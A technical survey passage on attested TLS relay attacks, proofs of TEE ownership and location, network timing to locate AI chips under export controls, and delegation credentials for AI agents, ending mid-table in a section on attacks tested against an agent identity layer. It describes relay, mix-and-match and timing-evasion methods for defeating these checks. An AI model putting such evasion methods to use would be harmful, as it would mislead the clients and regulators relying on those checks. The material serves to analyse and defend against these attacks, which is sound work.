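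An attacker who can read all of a TEE's memory has little need for a relay, because the passport scan will be in that memory too. The Mior attack also lets the host forge evidence, which defeats any binding. A relay with a stolen key matters most when only the key leaks, as with poor randomness or a key loaded from outside. The risk therefore depends on how each operator generates and stores its keys.

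Sardar and colleagues compare the severity score of 7.5 for their CVE with scores of 2.5 to 5.9 for several attacks on the hardware itself, and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. But the scores are weak evidence of which attacks are easier to carry out. OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) classifies the relay as a local attack of high complexity, and against Cocos AI it needs a stolen key, which an attacker might obtain through one of those hardware attacks.

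None of this helps a design that puts only the client's TLS nonce in the evidence, because an attacker can relay that evidence without having a key. Meta's updated design is stronger against this relay because it adds the server's public key to the evidence.

### Attesting after the handshake

The researchers prefer to produce the evidence after the handshake, when the application traffic secret exists and the two sides can bind the evidence to it. They also argue that most uses need repeated attestation, since a machine's state can change during a long connection. An agent that must produce evidence again later needs a post-handshake method anyway, so a second method inside the handshake only adds complexity. If the client needs evidence only once, it can ask for it immediately after connecting.

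Cocos AI's replacement design works in this order. As Oina and Miladinovic, in *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, explain, version 0.9.0 first completes a TLS 1.3 handshake. The client then sends a nonce, and both sides use it to export a value from the connection's secrets, the same technique that Hoyland and Patton proposed for web signatures. The agent puts the following hash in the spare field:

binding = H(public key ‖ exporter(label, nonce))

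The client computes the hash from its own end of the connection. If an attacker has relayed the evidence from another connection, the exported values differ and the check fails, even if the attacker has the agent's signing key. Oina and Miladinovic call this level 2 binding for in-handshake attestation, but their diagram shows the agent generating its evidence after the handshake. They report no formal proof of the new design.

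The main drawback is that the encrypted connection is established before the client has verified what is at the other end. Miladinovic and colleagues noted that the first application data could be sent before attestation was complete. The application therefore has to withhold confidential data until the client has verified the evidence, whereas a client that checks evidence during the handshake can abort the connection before it is established.

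A newer IETF draft, by Yaron Sheffer and four co-authors, keeps evidence in the handshake and adds a post-handshake step for repeated attestation. Sardar and colleagues object that the draft's in-handshake binding still contains no shared secret. They acknowledge that the post-handshake step may stop relays, but if it does, they see no reason to keep the in-handshake one. Sardar is not neutral, since he co-authored a competing draft that uses only post-handshake evidence.

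Generating evidence after the handshake does not by itself stop diversion. A strong binding shows that the evidence came from the machine at the other end of the connection, but that may be the wrong machine. In his February 2025 message, Sardar wrote that an early draft of post-handshake attestation appeared open to both diversion attacks, though nobody had yet analysed it formally. By April 2026 he knew of no attacks on post-handshake designs, but this does not prove that none exist.

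Some vendors would separate attestation from the connection. Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, accepts the researchers' results but objects to headlines that treated them as a failure of confidential computing. His company, Anjuna, sells software that attests each TEE, gives it a shared secret, and then uses the secret to set up the private connection. Because a machine that fails attestation never receives the secret, possession of it is a useful sign of earlier attestation. But the secret still has to reach the right TEE over a protected channel, so attestation must be soundly bound to that channel too. An attacker who could extract a TLS key from the TEE might also extract the shared secret, which would probably be valid for longer.

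### Endpoint-substitution relays

*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares designs by what an attacker would have to steal. It defines an endpoint-substitution relay by its outcome: the client accepts a substitute endpoint and sends it a secret request, which the attacker reads and passes to the genuine service. The traveller would receive a normal answer from the real shopping agent and have no reason to suspect anything.

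They identify two sufficient ways to achieve this. Let T be the ability to pass the client's check of the service's name, usually by holding its certificate key. Let R be access to a live TEE that the client's policy accepts, and let B be a copy of the secret that allows the genuine TEE to receive protected data. Then

T ∧ R ⟹ a successful relay

T ∧ B ⟹ a successful relay, even on ordinary equipment

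The first route also requires the attacker to be able to recover the request from the substitute set-up, and the second requires the genuine evidence to still apply to the new connection. In some designs, the service uses one key both to prove its name and to receive protected data, so an attacker who steals it gets both T and B. Gu and colleagues recommend keeping T and B separate and limiting how long the secret behind B remains useful.

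| Design | Secret the attacker must copy for B | Does the certificate key supply it? | How long the binding lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RA-TLS with a certificate authority | TLS certificate key | Yes | Long-lived |
| Alibaba's confidential AI service | Node's key for setting up sessions | No | Renewed periodically |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Node's key for decrypting requests | No | Renewed periodically |
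| TLS+RA | Server's y for the current connection | No | One session |
| TLSLatch | Server's y for the current connection | No | One session |

The last two rows also bear on the dispute about leaked keys. With a binding to the current session, a stolen certificate key is not enough, but an attacker who can copy y from the TEE's memory in time still succeeds. Oina and Miladinovic therefore go too far in claiming that an attacker would have to break the TLS key exchange itself.

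TLSLatch, Gu and colleagues' own design, adds attestation without changing the application, its certificates or its TLS software. An observer inside the confidential virtual machine monitors the server's handshake messages and checks that the server's key share, gʸ, came from a connection that ends inside that machine. It then requests evidence containing a hash of gʸ. On the client's device, a separate program lets the ClientHello through but holds back everything after it until the evidence passes verification. If the client received a different gʸ, the hashes do not match and the program drops the waiting data.

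Sardar and colleagues maintain that the binding must contain a shared secret, but gʸ is public. TLSLatch relies instead on the observer, the operating system and the TLS software to ensure that the matching y exists only inside the TEE. Gu and colleagues give a written security argument that assumes these components do so, and acknowledge that watching network packets alone cannot show that a key is confined to the TEE.

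In tests on Hygon hardware, TLSLatch completed 1-kilobyte requests 57 to 66% faster than a gateway that wraps one encrypted connection in another. For 64-megabyte requests, it took 44 to 82% less time than Alibaba's design, which encrypts the data a second time. The client must install software that can intercept its network traffic, and the security argument depends on switching off TLS session resumption, a common shortcut for reconnecting. A faster batch mode checks many connections together, but the client may already have sent its data before the check happens.

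### Relays inside the attested machine

PRA-TLS, by Sasaki and colleagues, defends against a relay closer to the program by using matching keys to check whether two enclaves share a machine. It applies to TEEs such as Intel SGX, which protect part of an application rather than a whole virtual machine. The enclave cannot contact the evidence-gathering software directly, so the application outside the enclave carries messages between them. If someone has tampered with that application, it can redirect the messages.

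Binding the enclave to the TLS connection would not reveal this, because the enclave really is at the other end. Sasaki and colleagues therefore collect two more kinds of evidence. A TPM signs the remote verifier's nonce and measurements of everything the machine loaded at start-up. The evidence-gathering software also measures the application's code when it calls the enclave. Once the matching-key check passes, the enclave places both kinds of evidence in its certificate.

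The formal proof of PRA-TLS treats TLS as a secure channel and leaves out the handshake details, so it does not test for the relays that Sardar and his co-authors found between the client and the server. PRA-TLS extends RA-TLS, which ties evidence to a TLS key, so an operator concerned about stolen keys would also need a stronger binding to the connection.

Checking the application also means trusting much more software. SGX normally protects an enclave even from the operating system's kernel, but PRA-TLS depends on the kernel to measure programs and control access to the TPM. The design also assumes that the kernel loads no modules while running, because a different loading order would change the measurements.

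## Proving whose machine an agent runs on, and where

A client can check an agent's attestation evidence and tie that evidence to its own connection. This establishes which program the client has reached, but not who owns the machine. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues point out in *Proof of Cloud* (2025) that evidence from Intel's and AMD's confidential virtual machines covers the processor model, its microcode and the software the virtual machine started with, but not the processor's location. A traveller's phone would accept the same evidence whether the travel company's agent ran in a Google data centre or on a server in somebody's garage.

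The travel company knows which of these is true because it chose the machine, but its customers can't check. Rezabek and colleagues describe the same problem for customers of a genomics firm, an online bank or an AI provider that handles confidential data on rented servers. The problem is worse in blockchain-based finance, where the participants don't trust each other and often have no stable identity.

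A server's location matters because someone with physical access to it can extract secrets from its TEE with inexpensive equipment, as two attacks published in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, showed. Intel and AMD do not claim to protect against such attacks, and a lasting fix needs new hardware, so for now a client has to rely on the server being in a guarded building.

### Genuine evidence with someone else's certificate

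A cloud provider could issue certificates for the machines in its data centres, but the client must also be able to tell which machine a certificate belongs to. *TEE Anchor* defines a proxy/relay attack that exploits a failure to check this. The attacker runs the expected program in a TEE on a machine he can physically reach, and obtains genuine evidence from it. He presents this evidence with a certificate that a trustworthy organisation has published for one of its own machines. Both documents are valid, and the client does not notice that they belong to different machines. The attacker can then physically attack his own machine to read the traveller's passport scan.

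Despite the name, this attack doesn't require a live relay, because anyone can download the certificate. Rezabek and colleagues describe a live version, the mix-and-match attack, which applies when the proof of ownership comes from a TPM, a security chip that signs statements about its machine and can include a fresh nonce. The attacker runs the confidential virtual machine on his own hardware and forwards every TPM request to an honest machine in the cloud. The client receives two fresh, genuine answers, but they come from different machines. The honest cloud machine is like the diner in mafia fraud, though Rezabek and colleagues don't make this comparison.

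A defence must therefore tie the proof of ownership to the machine that produced the evidence. The matching-key check by Sasaki and colleagues can show that two parts of a machine's evidence came from the same place, but it does not identify the owner.

### Certificates for individual processors

TEE Anchor, designed by Ao Sakurai of the Japanese company Acompany, uses the unique identifier that the major TEEs provide for each processor:

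1. When an organisation takes charge of a machine, it reads the identifier from data that the manufacturer has signed.
2. The organisation issues a certificate containing the identifier, and publishes it.
3. A client checks the machine's attestation evidence in the usual way. It then compares the identifier in the evidence, or in the manufacturer's certificates that come with it, with the one in the organisation's certificate.

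Evidence from the attacker's own machine has a different identifier, so it does not match. This is true even if the attacker has extracted that machine's signing key and can forge evidence, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to that machine.

TEE Anchor's extra check took about 5.2 milliseconds on Intel's TDX, or 36% of the time the ordinary check took. On Intel's SGX it took about 5.5 milliseconds, but this was only 4.5% of the ordinary check's time because that test used a remote verification service. These figures exclude the time needed to generate the evidence and send it to the client. TEE Anchor also supports AMD and Arm processors, though Sakurai could test the Arm version only in an emulator because no production hardware was available.

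Intel has proposed a similar scheme. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) specifies a signed statement that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner, preferably identified by a domain name. Owners, cloud providers or the companies that manage their machines, rather than Intel, sign these statements. The draft leaves each client to decide which signers to trust. The signer may not be the owner, so a client that needs to distinguish them has to check both names.

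The two schemes differ in how they deal with a machine that changes hands. An organisation using TEE Anchor can publish a list of revoked certificates, and checking the list added less than a millisecond. Intel's draft has no way to revoke a single endorsement. The signer can revoke its own signing certificate, but this cancels every endorsement that depends on it. Otherwise the client has to wait for the endorsement to expire, and Intel's software sets a default lifetime of five years. If an owner sold a server after one year, the buyer could keep presenting the old endorsement for another four. Bronk and colleagues recommend short lifetimes and a factory reset when a machine changes hands. The reset gives the machine a new identifier, so the old endorsement no longer matches.

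Cloud providers already offer some proof that a machine is theirs. AMD supplies registered providers with a signing key that replaces the processor's own, so the evidence shows which provider it came from. Flashbots, a blockchain research company where several of the DCEA researchers work, reports that Google now has a public registry where a client can look up an Intel machine's identifier to check whether the machine belongs to Google. But Flashbots argues in *Mind the Gap* that these methods do not generalise across clouds, because a client has to understand each provider's format and trust its particular certificates.

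### Adding a second security chip

Rezabek and colleagues' design, Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), combines the processor's evidence with a statement from a TPM that the cloud provider has certified. They describe two versions.

In the first version, the provider manages the server and gives each confidential virtual machine a virtual TPM, a software emulation of the chip. The virtual TPM and the processor both record what the virtual machine loaded as it started. The provider cannot alter the processor's record, so a TPM statement about a machine that loaded something different will not match it. But the provider runs the virtual TPM and issues its certificate, so this version still depends on the provider doing both honestly.

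The second version is for a customer who rents a whole server and installs the software that manages its virtual machines. That customer might be the attacker, so the client cannot trust this software. The defence adds three links:

- A physical TPM records which management software the server started, including the code of the virtual TPM.
- The virtual TPM can use its signing key only if this record has the expected value.
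- The confidential virtual machine puts a hash of the matching public key in its own attestation evidence.

The client can then follow the chain from the virtual machine to a physical chip that the provider has certified. To forward TPM requests between machines, an attacker will often need to modify the virtual TPM, and doing so would change the record.

Rezabek and colleagues proved that DCEA provides the same guarantees as an idealised TEE that can attest to its cloud location, even when the server's software is malicious. The proof assumes that nobody tampers with the hardware inside the data centre. They argue that a provider that attacked its own customers' machines would lose more in reputation and future business than it could gain. This argument is reasonable for a large company but applies less well to a bribed technician, whose physical tampering DCEA cannot detect.

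The extra chip also adds delay. According to *TEE Anchor*, which cites measurements from the DCEA paper, getting a statement takes about 300 milliseconds from a virtual TPM and 550 from a physical one. Sakurai also objects that TPMs have had security flaws of their own. The prototype runs on Intel TDX. AMD's current technology can't support the design because it doesn't record what a virtual machine loads after launch.

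### A shared registry of machines

The Proof of Cloud Alliance, which shares its name with Rezabek and colleagues' paper, keeps a public registry that links hardware identifiers to the buildings where the machines run. zkVerify (2025), a member of the alliance, explains that several members check and sign each entry, and that no single group can change the registry. Members can add entries but cannot remove earlier ones.

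This suits clients who don't want to trust a single owner's word, but it takes much more work. Sakurai lists physical visits by members, tamper-evident radio tags and a majority vote among the burdens of adding a machine.

| Defence | What it ties together | Whom the client trusts, besides the processor's maker | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE Anchor | Processor identifier and an organisation's certificate | The organisation | The organisation must keep its list of machines up to date |
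| Intel's ownership endorsements | Machine identifier and an owner's name | Whoever signed the endorsement | Intel only, with no revocation of single endorsements |
| DCEA | Processor's evidence and a certified TPM's statement | The cloud provider and its premises | 300 to 550 milliseconds for the TPM's statement |
| Proof of Cloud registry | Hardware identifier and a building | The alliance's members | Inspection and a vote for each machine |

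### What the owner's name leaves open

Anyone can rent a server from a large cloud provider, so a certificate from Google would be as accurate for a stranger's copy of the shopping agent as for the travel company's own. The traveller therefore still needs to see an ordinary TLS certificate in the company's name.

An owner's certificate does not reveal the relays found in attested TLS either, because the evidence and the certificate both describe the genuine machine.

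*TEE Anchor* argues that the certificate nonetheless helps. When the evidence contains the server's public key, the attacker also needs the private key. Sakurai assumes that the attacker could get it only through a physical attack, which a guarded data centre prevents. He explicitly excludes leaks caused by software bugs, and a guarded building does not protect against those or the other leaks that Sardar and colleagues warn of.

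A certificate also describes the machine as it was when the organisation registered it. If someone steals the server, the certificate stays valid until the organisation notices the theft and revokes the certificate. A timing check could in principle reveal that the machine has moved.

### Timing over the internet

Researchers have long used network delays to locate computers on the internet, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) cites examples going back to 2001. More recent work applies the idea to AI chips, because the United States restricts their export and officials want to know where they end up. Brass and Aarne compared the methods in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They advised against relying on GPS, which is cheap to fake and may not work inside a data centre.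 They preferred to have the chip exchange messages with trusted servers in known places, called landmarks.

The calculation is the same as in radio distance bounding, but light travels more slowly in optical fibre than through air, at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a reply takes Δt to arrive and the chip needs t_p to produce it, then the distance d satisfies

d ≤ 200 km/ms × (Δt − t_p)/2

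If the message travels through fibre and processing time is negligible, a round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within about 1,000 kilometres of the landmark. Each further millisecond adds 100 kilometres. Radio signals through air move at nearly the full speed of light, so a strict limit for the same 10 milliseconds would be 1,500 kilometres.

For export controls, even this may be precise enough. Suppose a US exporter sells a chip for use in Singapore, which is roughly 2,000 kilometres from the nearest part of China. If the chip answers a landmark in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it cannot be in China. It could still be in Malaysia, where a data centre may be only a few dozen kilometres from the landmark.

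A slow reply proves much less than a fast one. If the chip takes 40 milliseconds to answer, it could be anywhere within 4,000 kilometres of the machine timing it. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) calls the round-trip time one-sided evidence, because the operator can always add delay. A slow reply therefore does not show that the chip is outside a forbidden region. To confirm the chip's location, a verifier needs honest landmarks (timing machines at known locations) near where the chip is supposed to be.

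Honest replies are often slow too, because messages seldom take a direct route and may wait in congested equipment. *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016) proposed that three verifiers surrounding a website's claimed location should time its server's replies. It cites earlier measurements in which the edge of the network added about 5 milliseconds. If that figure is for the round trip, it adds 500 kilometres to the distance bound.

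A verifier can locate a chip more precisely by using past measurements to estimate how far a message usually travels in a given time. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes combining such estimates from several landmarks and choosing the most likely location. But an estimate based on ordinary internet traffic is easier to cheat than a bound based on the speed of light. Brass and Aarne warn that an operator with private fibre can avoid the usual congestion and detours, so its replies arrive sooner than the verifier expects and the chip seems closer than it is. The speed-of-light bound remains valid because the operator can't make a signal travel faster than light, but it may be too loose to be useful.

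### Why an agent's own replies cannot be timed

An AI model may take seconds to answer a question. If a verifier timed a two-second reply without knowing how much of that time was computation, the formula would show only that the agent was within 200,000 kilometres. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 kilometres apart, so any round trip longer than 200 milliseconds is consistent with every location on Earth.

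Subtracting the model's computing time does not help much, because that time depends on the question, the length of the answer and how busy the server is. If it varies by half a second, the distance is uncertain by 50,000 kilometres. The verifier also has to trust the operator's account of the computing time. An operator with a faster model could use the time saved to hide a longer signal path.

The TPM statements in DCEA are also too slow to establish location by timing. Each takes 300 milliseconds, which is longer than light takes to travel through fibre to the opposite side of the world and back. DCEA relies on the cloud provider's certificate for the location, so it does not need timing.

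The verifier could time a quick cryptographic reply, such as a signature on a nonce, instead of the model's response. An ordinary server can produce a signature in well under a millisecond, which adds less than 100 kilometres of uncertainty to the distance estimate. But this locates only the signing key, and the model may be running somewhere else.

If the operator can copy the chip's key, he can put the copy on a small computer next to the landmark. That computer will answer quickly while the chip works in another country, so the response time will reflect the small computer's location rather than the chip's.

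If the key cannot leave the chip, a small computer near the landmark has to forward each nonce to the chip and wait for the signature, and this round trip makes the reply arrive too late. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) therefore notes that a location check needs only a device that can reliably prove its identity, but is much more trustworthy if the device's key has strong physical protection.

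In distance bounding, the risk of losing a key is meant to deter a prover from helping an accomplice pass the check, which is known as terrorist fraud. That risk does not deter a chip's owner, who would only be giving the key to another of his own machines. This comparison does not come from the work on chip location, but it explains why that work depends so heavily on hardware that prevents the key from being moved off the chip.

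Even a key locked inside a chip may not be enough to show where the agent is running. An operator could leave one genuine chip near the landmark to answer the timing check and run the agent on different hardware elsewhere. To know that the chip that answered is also the one running the agent, the travel company's customer would need attestation evidence that covers the program, the timing key and the client's connection together.

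### How precisely chips can be located

Published figures for the accuracy of these checks vary widely:

- Brass and Aarne give a range of about 10 to 1,000 kilometres, depending on the method and the landmarks.
- The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for a US law on chip location, puts it at about 50 miles, or 80 kilometres.
- Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports about 20 miles, or 32 kilometres, at best. The figure comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

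The most detailed measurements are in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*. With 167 landmarks, the check placed an older Nvidia chip, the V100, within 270 kilometres of its declared site and rejected all 11 decoys. It narrowed the location of a newer chip, the B200, to 44 kilometres. By the fibre calculation, that distance corresponds to less than half a millisecond of round-trip time, so small delays in the network or the chip can greatly affect the estimate.

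*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* describes a design for rented chips that cannot produce their own attestation evidence. The design identifies each chip by physical characteristics of its silicon instead of by a secret key. The paper warns that network timing alone is open to relays, so the design uses this fingerprint to tie the timing to a particular chip. The paper claims to check identity and rough location for operators who cooperate. An export official dealing with a smuggler would want a stronger guarantee.

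In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) rate timing as a highly effective and unobtrusive way to verify a chip's location, but acknowledge that determined operators can evade it. A basic version has already worked on Nvidia's H100. They cite Brass and Aarne's cost estimates of under $1 million to develop the chip's software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of landmarks. The summary of Brass and Aarne's report gives a lower total of less than $1 million to set up a software-based system and run it for several years.

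The landmarks need protection, because an attacker who controls one can report false times. Avellar and Grunewald suggest placing many landmarks near countries where smuggling is likely, and keeping a central register of where each chip should be. They would use timing as a first check and send inspectors if something looked wrong. Timing works only after a chip is installed and connected to a network, so it cannot be used to track a chip in transit.

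Inspections can also be deceived. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme involved showing inspectors non-working copies of servers that carried the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers, after the real ones had gone to China. Inspectors who read only the labels would not have detected the substitution. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors also test whether the equipment works.

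A location check can be designed to reveal less about an honest operator. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a version in which the chip contacts the landmark, possibly without identifying itself, and does the timing. The chip can then sign a statement that it is in a permitted area without disclosing where. The verifier has to trust the chip to measure and report correctly, so this version needs more secure hardware than one in which the landmark does the timing.

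### Laws and company rules on chip location

The Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to show whether they have been diverted to a forbidden country. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. In November 2026 the Senate was considering it and two other chip-security bills for the annual defence bill.

The committee's version of the bill lists about four kinds of mechanism, including periodic inspections, and lets the Commerce Department choose among them (Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*), so the bill would not necessarily require timing. The department would have up to a year after the bill became law to require whichever it chose.

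The chip industry has disagreed about whether the technology is ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) cites an interview with Bill Foster, a congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, who said Nvidia's representatives had told him the company could do it. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm his account.

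On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software verifies the identity and location of Nvidia's products for audits by the US Commerce Department (IANS, *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, 2026). The software already covers more than 100,000 chips.

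Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start, which chips it would cover or what would happen to a company that refused. According to Voltgrid News, only Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips support the signed reports the software relies on, which would leave out older chips such as the H100.

A location check of this kind cannot show who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent computing power from a data centre in Malaysia, and the chips there will respond to a nearby landmark just as quickly as they would for a local customer. On 16 November, the Commerce Department announced a separate rule on remote access, arguing that companies could otherwise use data centres in third countries to get around the export restrictions. To apply such a rule, a data centre has to identify its customers by some means other than timing.

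## Delegated authority: tying an agent to the person or company behind it

An airline that receives a booking from an agent needs to know who authorised it, and neither the agent's program nor its machine's location can show this. South and colleagues propose a delegation credential that would let the airline check the agent, the user behind it and the user's permission together. They call this authenticated delegation, and they also want it to be auditable, meaning that everyone involved can check that nobody has altered the credentials.

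### From the traveller's grant to the airline's check

The proposal extends two widely used protocols. OAuth 2.0 lets a user give a program limited access to an account at another service, for example to read a calendar. OpenID Connect adds a way to establish who the user is. Both work with tokens, which are strings that a program presents to a service as proof of identity or permission. Suppose the traveller wants the travel company's agent to buy a ticket to Lisbon for under €300:

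1. The traveller logs in with an identity provider, which issues an ID token describing the traveller.
2. The traveller registers the agent with the provider, or the travel company's software does so in the background. The provider issues an agent-ID token, which identifies the agent and may describe its capabilities and limitations.
3. The traveller signs a delegation token. It contains hashes of the other two tokens, the permission to buy this ticket, the price limit and an expiry time. It may also give an address where services can check whether the traveller has withdrawn the permission.
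4. The agent finds a flight and sends the tokens to the airline with its booking.
5. The airline verifies the tokens through the provider. It confirms that the hashes match, that the delegation is still valid and that the booking is within the limit.

South and colleagues contrast this with pasting card details into the agent's prompt and telling it to keep to a budget. The limit then holds only if the model follows the instruction, and a mistake or an attack could prevent that. Under their proposal, the booking service stores the card and enforces the limit whatever the model does.

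Software can only enforce precise permissions, so South and colleagues prefer structured rules to ordinary language. A language model could draft the rules from the traveller's instructions for the traveller to review. South and colleagues acknowledge that the model may mistranslate the instructions, that the extra steps could discourage people, and that identity providers would learn a lot about their users.

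The agent may also delegate part of the job to another agent. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), cryptography can prevent further delegations from widening the original permissions, but the choice of permissions may still depend on a model.

A verifiable grant would also help to settle who is liable. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, people can be responsible for what their human agents do if a reasonable outsider would think they had authorised it. South and colleagues consider it uncertain how this applies to AI agents. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. With a signed delegation, the airline in the earlier example could check the agent's authority instead of relying on appearances.

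The proposal's threat model includes instance spoofing, in which someone uses a legitimate agent's ID with a different AI system. South and colleagues cite a defence by Alan Chan and colleagues, in which a digital signature covers both the ID and the system's output. Any change to the output, even a harmless one, invalidates the signature, so honest intermediaries that reformat messages would cause problems, as they do for signed web requests.

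### Stolen tokens and relayed logins

An ordinary OAuth token is a bearer token, so anyone who copies it can use it. Several protections limit what a thief can do.

An audience limit specifies which service a token is for. A token for an airline then fails at a bank, and a dishonest airline cannot use the tokens it receives to shop elsewhere in its customers' names. The limit does not prevent someone from using a stolen copy at the airline itself.

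A sender-constrained token works only with proof that the sender holds a particular key. DPoP ("demonstrating proof of possession"), which the IETF standardised in 2023, is one way to provide this proof. The agent creates a key pair, and the server puts a hash of the public key in the token it issues. With each request, the agent signs a short proof that covers the method, the address without its query string, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. A thief who has only the token cannot produce this proof.

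DPoP does not protect the request body, and an intermediary can forward the token and proof together. A service can reject repeated proof identifiers, or require each proof to include a nonce the service issued so that nobody can prepare proofs in advance. Neither measure stops an intermediary from delaying the original request and delivering it while the proof is still valid.

The other common method uses mutual TLS, in which both ends of a connection present certificates. The token contains a hash of the agent's certificate, and the service accepts the token only over a connection where the agent has proved that it holds the matching key. This is a form of channel binding, so it too stops working when a proxy decrypts the traffic. A service that runs its own proxy can have the proxy pass on the certificate details, but must then trust it to report them correctly.

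People face a similar relay attack when they log in. A phishing proxy is a fake website that passes everything the user types to the real one in real time. A one-time code from a phone does not stop this, because the proxy forwards the code too.

Passkeys and hardware security keys prevent this by binding the login to the website's name. The user's device creates a separate key for each website. At login, the browser supplies the name of the site it is connected to, and the device signs that name together with the site's nonce. A fake site has a different name, so the device finds no key for it. The real site would also reject a signature made for another name. This protection works even if the user does not notice that the site is fake. It is the verifier name binding that NIST ranks just below channel binding.

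The protection covers only the login. Afterwards, the website usually gives the browser a session cookie, which is a bearer token. South and colleagues criticise Operator, an early OpenAI browsing agent, for storing users' logins as cookies in its browser. They consider this insecure because users can then do little to revoke or limit the agent's access, or to check later what it did.

All these protections help a service establish that the right key was used, but not why its holder used it. If the travel company's keystore signs every booking its agent submits, anyone who can influence those bookings can obtain a valid signature without stealing the key. A key holder may also willingly authenticate for someone else by lending or renting out a credential.

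### Challenges between agents

Two agents from different organisations may have no identity provider in common. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent an identifier on a blockchain, where anyone can look up the agent's public key. Issuers trusted by the verifier sign credentials that state details such as which model the agent runs and which tools it can use.

To check another agent, the verifier sends it a nonce. The agent signs the nonce together with its credentials. The verifier looks up the agent's public key and checks the signature and the nonce. It also checks that it trusts the issuers and that the credentials belong to this agent and have not expired.

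Xu and colleagues define security against any attacker with realistic computing power who may control the network and any number of agents. An identity forgery makes an honest verifier accept a false identity, and a state forgery makes it accept false information about what an agent is currently able to do. AgentDID is secure if

Pr[an honest verifier accepts an identity or state forgery] ≤ negl(λ)

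where negl(λ) is a probability that becomes negligible as the security parameter λ grows.

The proof covers three ways to forge an identity, each of which would break one of its assumptions: signing without the private key, presenting a credential that no trusted issuer gave to that agent, and changing the public key on record. A relay attack does none of these, because the genuine agent signs the verifier's live nonce with its own key. The threat model includes impersonating an existing agent and using valid credentials out of context, so a relay arguably counts as an identity forgery that the proof doesn't cover. Xu and colleagues discuss replay attacks but not relay attacks. In their description, the agent signs the nonce and the credentials, but not the verifier's name or a value from the connection. If the agent also signed either of these, AgentDID would have the kind of protection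 that passkeys or channel binding provide.

AgentDID also checks an agent's current state. In a readiness probe, the agent must complete a small task, such as summarising a text, looking up the date and computing a hash, before a deadline. The proof defines readiness by what the verifier can observe, so an agent that obtained the answer from another system and signed it would also pass. In a context check, both agents hash their conversation records and compare the results. The proof treats a false hash as a forged signature, but an attacker who controls an agent can have it sign any hash without forging a signature.

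The tests measured speed and cost, not resistance to attack. Xu and colleagues ran between 1 and 50 pairs of agents at once, and a full check took about 13.5 seconds regardless of the number of pairs. Identity authentication took about 6.5 seconds, mostly waiting for the blockchain, and the readiness probe took about as long. A relay would add too little delay to be detected from the timing of either step. Registering an agent took about 15 seconds and would have cost an estimated $0.88.

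*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) requires both agents to prove their identities. Each agent has an identity card, signed by a registry, that ties its key to its developer, its code, its operator and the setting it runs in. The operator proves who they are by logging in through a service such as Google or GitHub. A separate program called the kernel holds the agent's private key and signs on its behalf, so an attacker who takes over the agent cannot copy the key.

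InterSAGE calls the exchange mutual attestation, although it checks identity cards and keys rather than hardware evidence. It has three modes:

- Two agents on the same machine share a kernel, which checks both of them without using the network.
- A trusted service passes challenges between the agents' kernels and issues the session tokens.
- The kernels contact each other directly and check each other's cards with the registry. No intermediary is necessary, but the check takes longer.

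After the check, the agents may do only what both their cards and the responding agent's own policy allow:

S_session = S_policy ∩ (S_A ∩ S_B)

Here S_A and S_B are the sets of permissions on the two cards. For example, if the shopping agent's card permits purchases but not refunds, a mistake in the airline's policy cannot let the agent request a refund in that session.

Zou and colleagues' threat model assumes an attacker who can intercept, replay and insert messages, and who may control an agent's behaviour but not its kernel. They name replay attacks but not relay attacks. Bengio and colleagues pointed out in 1991 that making both sides prove their identities does not stop a relay attack.

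Another weakness of the published exchange is that each kernel signs a nonce it generated itself. In an ordinary challenge and response, it would sign the one it received. The signature therefore doesn't show that the kernel made it for this particular check. Zou and colleagues rely on single-use nonces that expire after 60 seconds. The session's shared secret is a hash of the two nonces and the two signatures. In the direct mode all four cross the network, so the secret is protected only if the agents already have an encrypted connection. *InterSAGE* is a positioning paper that leaves tests and formal verification of the protocol to later work.

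### Attacks tested against an identity layer

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* reports tests against attacks. In ATI, each organisation issues certificates to its own agents and exchanges public keys with its partners. Software outside the agent's model checks the caller's key and certificate, then the agent's model, tools and system prompt. It also applies permission rules each time the agent reads or writes data, and keeps a signed log.

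The researchers simulated eight organisations, each with a team of five agents, though the attacks involved only two of them. They ran each of 14 attacks 75 times, with three repetitions for every combination of five models and five wordings. A panel of five models judged whether each attempt had been stopped.

| Attack | What ATI does | Stopped without ATI | Stopped with ATI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with no credentials | Blocks it | 20% | 100% |
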